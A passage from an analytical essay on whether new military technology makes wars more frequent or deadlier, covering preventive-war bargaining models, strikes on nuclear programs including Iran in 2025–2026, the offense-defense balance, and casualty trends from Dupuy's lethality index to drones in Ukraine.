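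States can sometimes bargain over power itself. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, because doing so can save it from attack. Chadefaux extended this argument in 2011 with a model in which shifts in power never lead to war if states can freely negotiate over the sources of their power. Demilitarized zones and abandoned weapons programs are real examples of such deals. They may be hardest to make when the shift comes from technology, because a state can give up a border province more easily than its knowledge of how to build a weapon.

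### Weapons that may or may not spread

In these models, everyone knows when power will shift. Real governments rarely know when a rival will obtain a new weapon. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, therefore gave each state a probability of getting it. Suppose one state has the weapon and its rival gets it in any period with probability $\lambda$. The first state would win a war with probability $p$ now and $p-D$ once both have the weapon. War costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ in every later period as well as the current one. The first state attacks if

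$$\frac{d\lambda}{1-d}\,\bigl[D-(c_A+c_B)\bigr] > (1-p)+c_A$$

A shift in power leads to an attack only if it is larger than the combined cost of war and likely enough. For example, suppose $d$ is again 0.9, the rival's new weapon would reduce the first state's chance of winning from 90 to 50 percent, and war costs each side a tenth of the prize per period. The first state will attack if its rival has more than about an 11 percent chance of getting the weapon each period, and will otherwise wait.

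Bas and Coe apply this to the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast, who then attacked tribes that had none. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes knew their advantage was temporary, because the traders would soon reach other coasts. But muskets also made fighting easier for the attackers, and potatoes, another import, helped them supply long raids. The tribes may have attacked simply because victory had become easy, without worrying about losing their advantage later.

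The American nuclear monopoly ended more peacefully. Officials in the Truman administration seriously discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Historians usually explain their restraint by moral objections or by how hard the war would have been to fight, since the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and had few bombs. Bas and Coe add that American intelligence expected the first Soviet test around 1953. If the chance of a test was low until then, the United States could wait and decide later. That opportunity ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

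In support of this, Bas and Coe note that the United States rearmed within about two years of deciding to, so it could have prepared for war earlier if the danger had seemed close. They accept that they can't tell from the model whether American leaders were waiting or had ruled out war altogether. President Eisenhower still considered preventive war after the Soviet test. In a 1953 letter, he worried about the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union and wondered whether duty might require the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate danger, in which a state attacks because staying armed forever would cost more than a war. If rapid invention forces states to replace their weapons sooner, it makes keeping the peace this way more expensive.

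War can also start before either side has a new weapon. In Bas and Coe's model, this can happen when one side expects the weapon to leave it worse off, or when both sides expect a war once either gets it. Some historians argue that Israel's nuclear program helped cause the Six-Day War of 1967, because Israel feared that Egypt would bomb its reactor, but others dispute the evidence.

In Bas and Coe's model, states that don't know what will be invented next have little reason to fight over it, because most new technologies barely change the balance of power. They expect more preventive wars when a powerful weapon is already known and is spreading to new places. Europeans, for example, had used firearms for centuries before the Musket Wars. A graph comparing wars with dates of invention would not show this pattern, because the danger depends on when a weapon reaches a particular pair of rivals.

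### What rivals can see

Bas and Coe assume that states keep trying to get the new weapon. In a model by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, the weaker state decides whether to start a program, and war depends on how well its rival can observe this decision. If the rival could see every program and would attack any that threatened a large enough shift in power, the weaker state would not start such a program, and there would be no war.

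Secrecy removes this restraint. Suppose a successful program would leave the rival worse off by 5 units, and a war to stop it would leave the rival worse off by 2. The rival would gain by attacking whenever it thought the chance of a hidden program was above 40 percent. If the weaker state never armed, the rival would never attack, but then arming in secret would be safe. In Bas and Coe's account, the weaker state therefore sometimes arms, and the rival sometimes attacks without being sure. Some of these attacks hit states that have no program. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after accusing it of hiding weapons programs that inspectors later failed to find.

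Bas and Coe reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, a rival that could watch a program's progress would know exactly when to strike, so concealment protects the state that is arming and can prevent a war. The two results differ because good surveillance discourages states from starting a program but increases the danger to a state that has already started one.

### Testing the theory on many wars

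A statistical test needs to measure what leaders expect, but most datasets record only what happened. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, another state was more likely to start a war against it. This fits the theory if leaders' expectations roughly matched the model's forecasts.

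A simpler test found a much weaker link. In *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, Miles Williams looked at pairs of states that could plausibly have fought between 1816 and 2010. He used the standard index of national capabilities to measure how much the balance between them changed from one year to the next, and checked whether a militarized dispute began in the year before the change. Disputes were more likely before larger shifts. The link was statistically significant, but he describes the practical difference as negligible.

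The small effect may be partly due to how power is measured. The index counts things such as soldiers, military spending, steel and population, so a new weapon may hardly affect it. Large yearly changes are also rare. The average shift was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what would result if one state's index grew by 9 percent while the other's stayed the same. Disputes could also cause shifts in power, since a state in a dispute often recruits soldiers and buys weapons, which changes the balance the following year.

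Neither test separates shifts in power caused by technology from those caused by population, alliances or economic growth. Both support the view that expected shifts make war more likely, but they don't show how often new weapons are responsible.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear programs provide a more direct test, because they threaten a large shift in power and researchers know which states had one. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

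A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the clearest predictors. In the 2010 version by Fuhrmann and Kreps, the estimated effect was 2.8 times its standard error. Other researchers later obtained the same figure from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the explanation.

The finding about deterrence is harder to accept, because the measure combines attacks with plans that were never carried out. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, governments often dropped their plans because of the likely consequences. The United States considered striking China's program in the early 1960s, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons, and North Korea's in 1994, but held back partly because of the military consequences. India planned several times in the 1980s to destroy a Pakistani enrichment plant, and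 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved one raid that was called off at the last minute. India held back partly because it feared condemnation. The likely consequences may therefore have little effect on whether a state considers an attack but still determine whether it carries one out.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to about 2010. Most happened during wars that had already begun for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 came without warning, but neither led to a war. The 1981 raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Until recently, fear of nuclear programs had led states to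 plan many attacks and carry out some air raids, but it had very rarely started a new war.

### The strikes on Iran

Iran is now the clearest exception. On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites while Iran and the United States were still in talks, and the United States joined in. A ceasefire came after 12 days. Iran reported at least 610 deaths and Israel 28, according to Al Jazeera's *US, Israel bomb Iran* (2026). The same article reports that the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, two days after another round of talks ended without a breakthrough. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* classifies the conflict as an interstate war. It reports that a ceasefire and a June memorandum stopped the large-scale fighting, but the two sides kept exchanging strikes. By late July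 at least 21 American service members had died, according to Task & Purpose's *Tracking America's latest conflict*.

The case fits the pattern that Fuhrmann and Kreps found, since Iran had a long history of hostility with both attackers. It fits the bargaining model less well. President Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that he presented no evidence. If Iran was not close to a bomb in February 2026, the attackers may have acted because the earlier strikes had weakened it and made war look less risky. Trump also spoke of eliminating threats from the Iranian government in general, so the nuclear program was not the only motive.

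The strikes badly damaged Iran's main nuclear sites but also made its program harder to observe. In July 2025 Iran passed a law that halted cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors. A year after the first bombing, Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to the sites or to its enriched uranium, according to Murphy's *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026). Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. In November the agency could not verify a stockpile of 441 kilograms of enriched uranium or inspect an underground enrichment plant, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear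 Plant* (2026). In Debs and Monteiro's model, such uncertainty makes attacks based only on suspicion more likely, so one preventive war can increase the risk of another.

### Large shifts that passed without war

Many larger shifts in power did not lead to war between the states involved. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, the Soviet Union lost its empire and then broke up, and China grew from a poor country into a great power. Nine more states have built nuclear weapons since 1945, and apart from the disputed case of Israel in 1967, no rival started a war to stop them.

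The bargaining model can explain these cases. The expected losses from war may have been too great, the shift in power too slow, or the rival's success a surprise, and some states may have given up weapons programs because they expected an attack. But nobody measured the expected shift or losses beforehand, so it is easy to choose values afterward that fit whatever happened. A fair test would also need to include shifts that states avoided. If the threat of war stopped a program before it began, the case is missing from the data because there was no new weapon and no attack.

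## The advantage of attack and the expectation of easy victory

A weapon that both sides own can still make war more likely if it helps the attacker. The offense-defense balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend, given the technology of the time. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) finds the idea of this balance throughout current policy debates, from crises in East Asia to the possible benefits of striking first with cyber weapons.

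### Why easier attack could lead to war

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known version of the argument in 1978. It starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe. If defense has the advantage, the neighbors can restore their safety by buying fewer weapons than the first state did, and the arms race dies down. If attack has the advantage, they need to buy more than it did, and in a crisis each state may do better by striking first.

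The dilemma also depends on whether offensive and defensive weapons look different. A state can show that it isn't planning an invasion by building only fixed fortifications, but not by buying weapons suited to both attack and defense. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, and that Europe before 1914 resembled this case.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) lists ten ways in which easy conquest raises the risk of war. It tempts greedy states to expand, drives frightened ones to seize territory for protection, and makes others resist such gains more fiercely. Striking first and waging preventive war both become more attractive. Governments negotiate less, keep more secrets, build weapons faster, and try to change the situation suddenly before rivals can object. They also choose more offensive weapons and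 alliances, which makes conquest easier still.

Van Evera illustrates this with surprise attacks. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. If attackers need three times as many forces as the defender to conquer a country, the surprise gains them little. If they need only one and a half times as many, it determines which side can conquer the other. He adds that the same dangers arise if leaders wrongly believe that attack is easy.

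More frequent wars need not be deadlier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which a strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. In this model, states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to keep the peace, and the wars are large when peace fails.

### War in Europe before and after Napoleon

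In the draft paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) tested the argument on great power wars. He thought it practically impossible to add up the effects of every fort, rifle and road, so he judged each period by how its wars went. He took long wars with few decisive battles as evidence that defense had the advantage, and short, decisive wars as evidence that attack did.

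By this measure, defense had the advantage from 1648 to 1789. Armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, and commanders couldn't let their troops search for food unguarded because the troops might desert. Napoleon's soldiers were more motivated, so his mass army could live off the land and move faster. Better roads and later railways also made quick conquest easier. The table uses Levy's list to compare the two periods.

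| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| All wars involving a great power | 32 | 18 |
| Median length of all these wars | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average great power battle deaths per war | 152,000 | 39,000 |

Great powers fought one another less than a third as often when attack had the advantage, which is the opposite of what Jervis's argument predicts. If such wars had arrived at random at a constant rate, the chance of four or fewer of the 24 falling in the later period would be about 1 percent. The rate of all wars involving a great power fell much less, from 0.22 to 0.18 a year, which could easily be chance. These wars were also smaller, so the number of great power soldiers killed per year fell by about four-fifths.

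Fearon suggests that easier attack can deter war by making defeat more dangerous. In his example, a state values a share $x$ of the territory at $\sqrt{x}$, so losing its last province matters more than gaining another. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, fighting is worth as much to this state as keeping 25 percent of the territory for certain. Two such states would both prefer peace under any division that gives each more than 25 percent. War is safer if there is a third, equally likely outcome, a stalemate that leaves each state with half. Each state then demands at least 32 percent, so fewer peaceful divisions satisfy both.

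There is some evidence that war became more dangerous for rulers. From 1648 to the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne after a war. Fearon cites a study of 1815 to 1975 in which 44 percent of regimes that started and lost a war fell violently during the war or within three years. States that started wars also won more often after 1800 than before, which is consistent with leaders having become more careful about which wars to start.

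Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders in history argued for caution because attack was easy. Politics also changed along with technology. After the French Revolution, monarchs increasingly had to justify wars to their own people, and the settlement of 1815 resolved many old disputes. Since the study compares only two long periods, it can't separate these explanations. But it is evidence against a strong, simple link between easier attack and more frequent war.

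Two other facts fit Jervis's argument better. Great powers have not fought one another directly on a large scale since nuclear weapons made conquering them almost impossible. Attack is also easier at short distances, and 59 of 67 interstate wars since 1815 were between states that shared a border or were less than 150 miles apart by sea. But as Fearon notes, neighbors may also have more to quarrel about.

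### Inferring the balance from the wars

Van Evera reached nearly the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. He judged whether technology, doctrine and other military factors favored attack or defense, combined this with the state of alliances, and estimated what leaders believed about the overall balance. "Neither" in the table means he thought the balance lay in between.

| Period | Military factors favored | Leaders thought the overall balance favored | War among great powers |
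|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Neither | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Low |

Beliefs about the advantage of attack closely match the amount of war, but the military factors match it very poorly for 1890 to 1918. However, Van Evera made these estimates himself, and he already knew which periods were violent.

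Van Evera classifies the years after 1815 as favoring defense because governments gave up mass armies, but Fearon classifies them as favoring attack because governments now knew how to raise such armies, and a rival with a small army would be an easy target. Which theory those forty years of peace support therefore depends on whose classification is used.

Fearon objects that if the balance includes alliances, such as Britain's willingness to help the weaker side, the theory comes close to the claim that war is less likely when states act to prevent it. Including alliances also makes the overall balance a poor test of the effects of technology.

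Van Evera's argument about ancient China, his second case, is partly circular. He argues that attack became easier between 722 and 221 BC and that war grew more violent. He measures the ease of attack partly by the fall in the number of independent states from two hundred to one, but the wars he wanted to explain largely caused that fall. Fearon's method is less circular because it uses the length of wars to explain their frequency. But it can rate a new weapon only after armies have used it in several wars, and wars can also be short because one side is stronger.

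Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* proposes measuring the balance by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Researchers can make this comparison without waiting for a war, but the result can differ for every pair of states, so it is hard to turn into a single figure that could explain how many wars begin worldwide.

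### Railways, guns, tanks and nuclear weapons

*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examines four technologies since 1850 separately. Railways and tanks made armies more mobile, which is supposed to help attackers. Modern artillery and rifles, and later nuclear weapons, increased firepower, which is supposed to help defenders.

He found that these labels often don't fit. According to *War and the Engineers*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of his book on the same subject, defenders could also use greater mobility, and attackers could get around greater firepower. Lieber concludes that technology sometimes favors one side, but he contradicts Van Evera by arguing that beliefs about the balance "have little effect on the likelihood of war".

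The review objects that Lieber separates weapons from the way armies use them, while Van Evera treats them together. Tanks are an example of why this difference matters. Germany used them to conquer France in 1940, but during the Cold War many analysts thought defense had the advantage in a tank war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Fearon argues that Germany's early skill with tanks changed the balance of power between Germany and its enemies, not necessarily the balance between attack and defense.

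### How larger forces can reverse the advantage

The balance can also change with the size of the forces, even if the weapons stay the same. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for at most 10,000 soldiers per side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly across them. At each crossing, the attacker loses two soldiers for every one the defender loses.

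Equal growth in both armies first helps the attacker and then the defender. If each side has 10,000 soldiers, the defender can place only 1,000 at each of the ten crossings. The attacker sends its whole army to one crossing, loses 2,000 soldiers and gets 8,000 through. With 30,000 on each side, the attacker can fill three crossings with 10,000 soldiers each and get 12,000 through in total. With 50,000 on each side, the defender has 5,000 soldiers at every crossing, enough to stop all 10,000 attackers who fit there.

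France's defenses in 1940 had a gap of this kind. The fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that doubling both sides' resources might have favored France. They see the same pattern in software, where defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws that attackers could use. But they expect growth in resources to keep favoring the attacker in missile attacks on ships, because defenders can't block every path through the air.

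They take no position on whether an advantage for attack causes war. But if the balance between attack and defense can reverse as armies buy more of the same weapon, knowing that technology is changing quickly, or even which weapon is new, isn't enough to tell which of the two will benefit.

### When both sides expect to win

New weapons can also make war more likely by making its result harder to foresee. Suppose each side estimates its own chance of winning, $p_1$ and $p_2$, a prize worth $V$, and costs of war $c_1$ and $c_2$. No peaceful division satisfies both sides if

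$$p_1 + p_2 > 1 + \frac{c_1 + c_2}{V}$$

If a territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10, no division of the territory will satisfy both sides when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 percent. For example, if each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects to gain 60 by fighting, and a territory worth 100 can't be divided to give both that much.

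This can happen even if neither side is biased. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and their estimates independently follow a bell curve centered on 50 percent. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the estimates add up to more than 120 percent about 0.2 percent of the time. If a new weapon doubles the standard deviation to 10 points, this rises to about 8 percent. Pessimistic errors don't offset the danger, because they only make both sides more willing to settle. The increase would be smaller if each side learned from the other's readiness to fight.

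Van Evera thinks arms races encourage false optimism because rapid military change confuses leaders about who is stronger. But his cases show that such optimism doesn't require new weapons. In 1792, France, Austria and Prussia each expected their enemies to collapse quickly. One Prussian leader advised officers against buying many horses, because "the comedy will not last long". The French revolutionaries expected oppressed people across Europe to rise up in support. Both sides misjudged politics more than technology, and the wars lasted, with interruptions, until 1815.

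### What leaders believed in 1914

By 1914, all of Europe's major armies planned to attack. Germany meant to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. General Joseph Joffre argued in 1913 that France needed a larger permanent army because reservists would take three or four weeks to be ready, and by then a war would already be decided. Prussia's quick victories between 1864 and 1871 had encouraged the expectation of short wars.

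The fighting soon proved them wrong. Fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches stopped attackers, and railways brought defenders reinforcements faster than the attackers could bring up their own. Artillery had helped armies win quickly in earlier wars, but in 1914 it couldn't restore rapid movement.

Van Evera argues that the belief that attacking gave an advantage helped turn the crisis of July 1914 into a war. Russia and France mobilized early to avoid being caught unprepared, and Germany and Austria-Hungary thought their chance to act was disappearing. Jervis notes that there was no similar rush to attack at sea, because commanders knew that mines, submarines and coastal defenses protected enemy fleets in port.

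The First World War illustrates the theory better than it tests it. Fearon points out that theorists took many of their ideas about the dangers of attack from that war and then used it to confirm them. Belief in the advantage of attack was also at its strongest from about 1890, yet 24 years passed before a major war in Europe. Fearon suggests that leaders hesitated because they thought a defeated country could lose everything.

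Some historians also doubt that leaders expected a short war. Helmuth von Moltke, who had commanded Prussia's quick victories, warned the German parliament in 1890 that the next war could last seven years or even thirty. His nephew, who led the general staff in 1914, had also warned of a long struggle. Lieber's *War and the Engineers* uses recently opened archives to challenge common beliefs about the war's origins. A country that fears losing a long war has good reason to gamble on a short one, so planning for a quick victory doesn't prove that leaders expected one. If German leaders thought this way, fear of Russia's future strength explains their decision better than overconfidence does.

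### Quick victories and cautious leaders

The defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that aggressors often expect a quick and fairly easy victory, partly because of new technology. After Germany's tanks and aircraft defeated France in 1940, Hitler invaded the Soviet Union without giving his troops winter coats. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to win in Vietnam, and precision weapons to make the 2003 war in Iraq easy. Iraq's government fell quickly, but the fighting continued for years.

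These examples are better evidence that overconfidence leads to war than that new technology does. O'Hanlon mentions no new weapon behind North Korea's overconfidence in 1950, and he attributes Russia's overconfidence in 2022 to its easy seizure of Crimea eight years earlier. His list also includes only wars that happened, most of which went badly. To show that new weapons make such wars more likely, he would also need to count the leaders who had a new weapon and did not attack.

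The American nuclear monopoly is one such case, since the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union but held back. Britain and France were cautious in 1939 because, after the last war, they expected heavy losses in any attack. They did not launch a major offensive while much of the German army was in Poland, which gave Hitler more freedom to choose his next target. Germany also waited, and attacked France in May 1940 only after its generals had a believable plan for a decisive victory. This fits O'Hanlon's argument but also shows that one side's caution can help an aggressor.

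Nuclear weapons are the strongest example of a technology that encourages caution, because even a successful attack could lead to the attacker's destruction. But leaders were slow to learn this, and Van Evera thinks the United States and the Soviet Union competed much harder than their security required because they did not fully understand how difficult conquest had become. The peace after 1945 also continued a decline in great power wars that Fearon traces back to 1495. Lieber and Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, argue that the ability of both sides to destroy each other doesn't guarantee peace, and that rapid technological change in this century will weaken deterrence.

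## Deadlier weapons and the number of people killed

How many soldiers die in a war depends on more than the weapons. For each side, the number of combat deaths is roughly

$$\text{deaths} = N \times T \times r \times f$$

where $N$ is the average number of soldiers in the fighting, $T$ is the number of days they fight, $r$ is the share of them who become casualties (killed or wounded) each day, and $f$ is the share of casualties who die. Deadlier weapons increase $r$ if nothing else changes. But armies respond by spreading out, which reduces $r$, and better medicine reduces $f$. Railways and nationalism worked in the other direction, by helping governments to raise larger armies and keep them fighting.

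### An index of deadliness

The American colonel and military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to put a number on the deadliness of weapons. In the 1960s he directed a study for the US Army, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). It drew on 58 case studies by 21 authors, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017). For most weapons, the index is

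$$L = s \times n \times e \times \left(1+\sqrt{d}\right) \times a \times b$$

Here $s$ is the number of strikes per hour, $n$ the number of people each strike could hit, and $e$ the chance that a hit disables someone. The range $d$ is in thousands of yards, $a$ is accuracy and $b$ is reliability. An American Springfield rifle of 1903, which could fire 600 shots an hour at a range of 800 yards, has an index of 778. Aircraft and tanks receive additional points for speed and the ability to survive hits.

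| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Seventeenth-century musket | 19 |
| Eighteenth-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-nineteenth-century rifle | 154 |
| Springfield rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| Machine gun, First World War | 12,730 |
| 105-millimeter howitzer, Second World War | 644,000 |
| Fighter-bomber, Second World War | 3,037,900 |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 |

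Many of the inputs are guesses, such as the assumption that one sword blow in five disables its target. For shells and bombs, the index assumes one person in every four square feet of the area hit. It therefore measures what a weapon could do to a crowd packed more tightly than any army under fire.

Dupuy's team also compared eight Napoleonic battles with eight from the American Civil War. The Civil War rifle had an index more than three times as high as the Napoleonic musket's, but in battle each rifle caused only 1.84 times as many casualties. Artillery became less effective because the longer range of rifles made armies fight farther apart. Each Napoleonic cannon caused 3.4 times as many casualties as a Civil War cannon. The average army lost almost the same share of its soldiers in both sets of battles.

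### How armies spread out

The next table shows how much firepower a typical force of 100,000 soldiers had and how much ground it occupied. The first two columns of figures come from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, and the third is their ratio.

| War | Combined index of the force | Area in square miles | Index per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 million | 8 | 0.7 million |
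| American Civil War | 14.3 million | 10 | 1.4 million |
| First World War | 233 million | 140 | 1.7 million |
| Second World War | 1,281 million | 1,727 | 0.7 million |

Between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, the firepower of such a force grew about 233-fold and the area it occupied about 215-fold, so firepower per square mile hardly changed. Firepower per square mile was about twice as high in the two intervening wars. Dupuy's team concluded that armies in those wars had new weapons but had not yet found the right tactics for them. Armies typically took 15 to 20 years to adopt a new weapon after its invention, and longer to learn to use it well. They fully adapted to the rapid-fire weapons of the late nineteenth century only in 1918, when Germany began to use small teams that combined several kinds of weapon.

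This suggests one way rapid technological change could make wars deadlier. If weapons improve faster than tactics, soldiers die in large numbers until their commanders catch up. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only four wars. It is also partly circular, because the team treated a drop in an army's own casualties as one sign that the army had mastered a weapon. The historian Theodore Ropp, who contributed to the study, thought that small units often learned to protect themselves from new weapons faster than they learned to attack with them. If so, the dangerous period may be shorter for defenders than for attackers.

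Dupuy later found that average daily losses in battle had fallen since 1600, apart from temporary rises during the Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War. According to his figures in the Dupuy Institute's *Attrition In Future Land Combat* (2017), winning divisions in Western Europe during the Second World War lost 1 to 2 percent of their soldiers a day, and losing divisions lost 2 to 3 percent. That is 150 to 450 people a day in a division of 15,000. Loss rates in the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 were about the same, and nobody has established whether they have fallen since. Lawrence says in *Dispersion versus Lethality* that soldiers also fought from farther away and made better use of cover. He thinks these changes together more than canceled the increase in firepower.

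The 1964 study is evidence for the early part of this decline. In the Thirty Years' War, an average of 15 percent of the winning side's soldiers and 30 percent of the losing side's were killed or wounded in a battle. By the wars of the French Revolution, these figures had fallen to 9 and 16 percent. The study's figures for the world wars are higher, at about 20 percent, but they are not comparable because they come from intense combat in selected major battles.

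Lower daily losses do not make a war less deadly if the fighting lasts longer. Battles in the seventeenth century usually ended within a day or two, whereas armies in the world wars fought for months. A division that lost 2 percent of its soldiers a day and received no replacements would lose 15 percent in eight days and 30 percent in eighteen. Within three weeks, it would have lost a larger share of its soldiers than the average losing army in a battle of the Thirty Years' War.

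### Drones in Ukraine

Artillery caused most of the casualties in the first years of the war in Ukraine, but drones have since become the main cause. Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, told The New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of deaths and injuries on both sides. Commanders put the share as high as 80 percent in some battles. These are estimates by one side in the war, and they don't show how many of these casualties would have been avoided without drones.

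Armies have responded to drones much as Dupuy would have expected, by moving in smaller groups and hiding more. The Dupuy Institute describes how this could reduce losses by leaving fewer targets on the battlefield. But constant surveillance makes it easier to fight at night, when casualties have usually been lower, and long-range weapons expose supply troops who were once fairly safe.

Uppsala counted at least 94,700 deaths in the war in 2025, or about 260 a day. The opposing armies have well over a million members between them, so this daily rate is low for their size, even if the true toll is several times higher. The war has become one of the deadliest of recent decades mainly because so many people have fought in it for so long.

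### Wounds that no longer kill

Death counts understate the violence of modern war because medical care now saves more of the wounded. Fazal (2014), in *Dead Wrong?*, argues that war has become less fatal but not necessarily less frequent. In *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, published by International Security, she reports that armies for centuries had about three wounded soldiers for each one killed, compared with between 10 and 17 in recent American wars. She attributes the change to better preventive care, new ways to stop bleeding, quick evacuation by helicopter, and body armor.

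A war with 1,000 deaths has 4,000 casualties if three people are wounded for each death, and 11,000 if ten are. In an article for Good Authority, Fazal therefore objects to treating a war with 1,000 battle deaths in 1820 as similar to one with 1,000 today. Armed conflict appears to have declined by 50 percent since 1946 if only deaths are counted, but she estimates that the decline is less than 20 percent if the wounded are included.

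The American ratio of wounded to killed may not apply elsewhere. In the 1964 study, the ratio was about 3.5 to one in most earlier wars, 5.2 to one in a major battle of the First World War, and 3.4 to one in Normandy in 1944. The Dupuy Institute puts it at about four to one in modern combat, although it counts missing soldiers, captured soldiers and those who later died of their wounds among the wounded. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States controlled the air and could usually fly its wounded to a hospital within an hour. Drones in Ukraine make such evacuations much harder.

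Spagat and colleagues, who see the lives saved by medicine as part of the decline of war, think that counting only battle deaths understates how much less deadly war has become, because it leaves out a large fall in deaths from disease. Until the Second World War, more American soldiers died of infectious disease than of enemy action in every war the country fought, and British deaths from disease also fell sharply. Their argument is fair for a soldier's risk of dying, but a count that omits the wounded still makes recent fighting look milder than it was.

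Medicine might even make wars more frequent. In *Military Medicine and the Changing Costs of War*, Fazal argues that governments and voters underestimate the cost of war when they look mainly at deaths, because wounded veterans need care for decades. Underestimating the cost makes a war easier to start. She offers this as a warning and does not test whether governments with better medicine start more wars.

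### Railways, nationalism and larger armies

While individual soldiers became safer in battle, armies grew. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the size of armies in 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They attribute the rise of mass armies mainly to railways, which could carry and supply far more soldiers than roads could. If they are right, railways, a civilian technology, did more to make the world wars possible than many weapons did. They argue that missiles and precision-guided bombs then helped to shrink armies in the late twentieth century, because governments that could strike from a distance needed fewer soldiers.

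Lars-Erik Cederman, Camber Warren and Didier Sornette give more weight to politics. In *Testing Clausewitz* (2011), they compared the sizes of interstate wars over five centuries and found that the largest wars became larger at some point between 1770 and 1810. They attribute this to nationalism, because after the French Revolution governments could call on citizens who identified with the state.

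The dates favor nationalism as the explanation for the first increase, since public railways did not spread until the 1830s and Napoleon's soldiers still used flintlock muskets and smoothbore cannon. But Onorato and his coauthors found little evidence that the French Revolution sharply increased the share of people in the army. Nationalism could still explain the increase if it made governments and soldiers willing to accept heavier losses and fight for longer, even before armies grew much relative to population. Railways could have made armies larger later in the century. The higher loss rates of the Napoleonic Wars fit this account, although Napoleon's habit of attacking in dense columns could also explain them.

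Armies grew while each soldier's risk of death fell, and the two changes may have roughly canceled each other out. *Is War Less Deadly?*, another chapter of Miles Williams's online textbook, examines wars between states from 1816 to 2014. The typical number of deaths per war showed no trend, but deaths fell relative to the size of the armed forces involved, the population of the warring countries and the world population. Williams used the highest available estimate of deaths for each war. He notes that medicine, tactics and population growth could all explain the pattern. His result is evidence against the simplest form of the severity claim, since weapons became thousands of times more powerful while the typical death toll stayed about the same.

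### Deadlier wars compared with more wars

Even if a new weapon did make every war deadlier, the number of large wars would rise less than one might expect. In the power law that Clauset fitted, the chance that a war passes a large size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-0.53}$. If every war killed twice as many people, the wars above $x$ would be those that used to pass $x/2$. Their number would increase by a factor of

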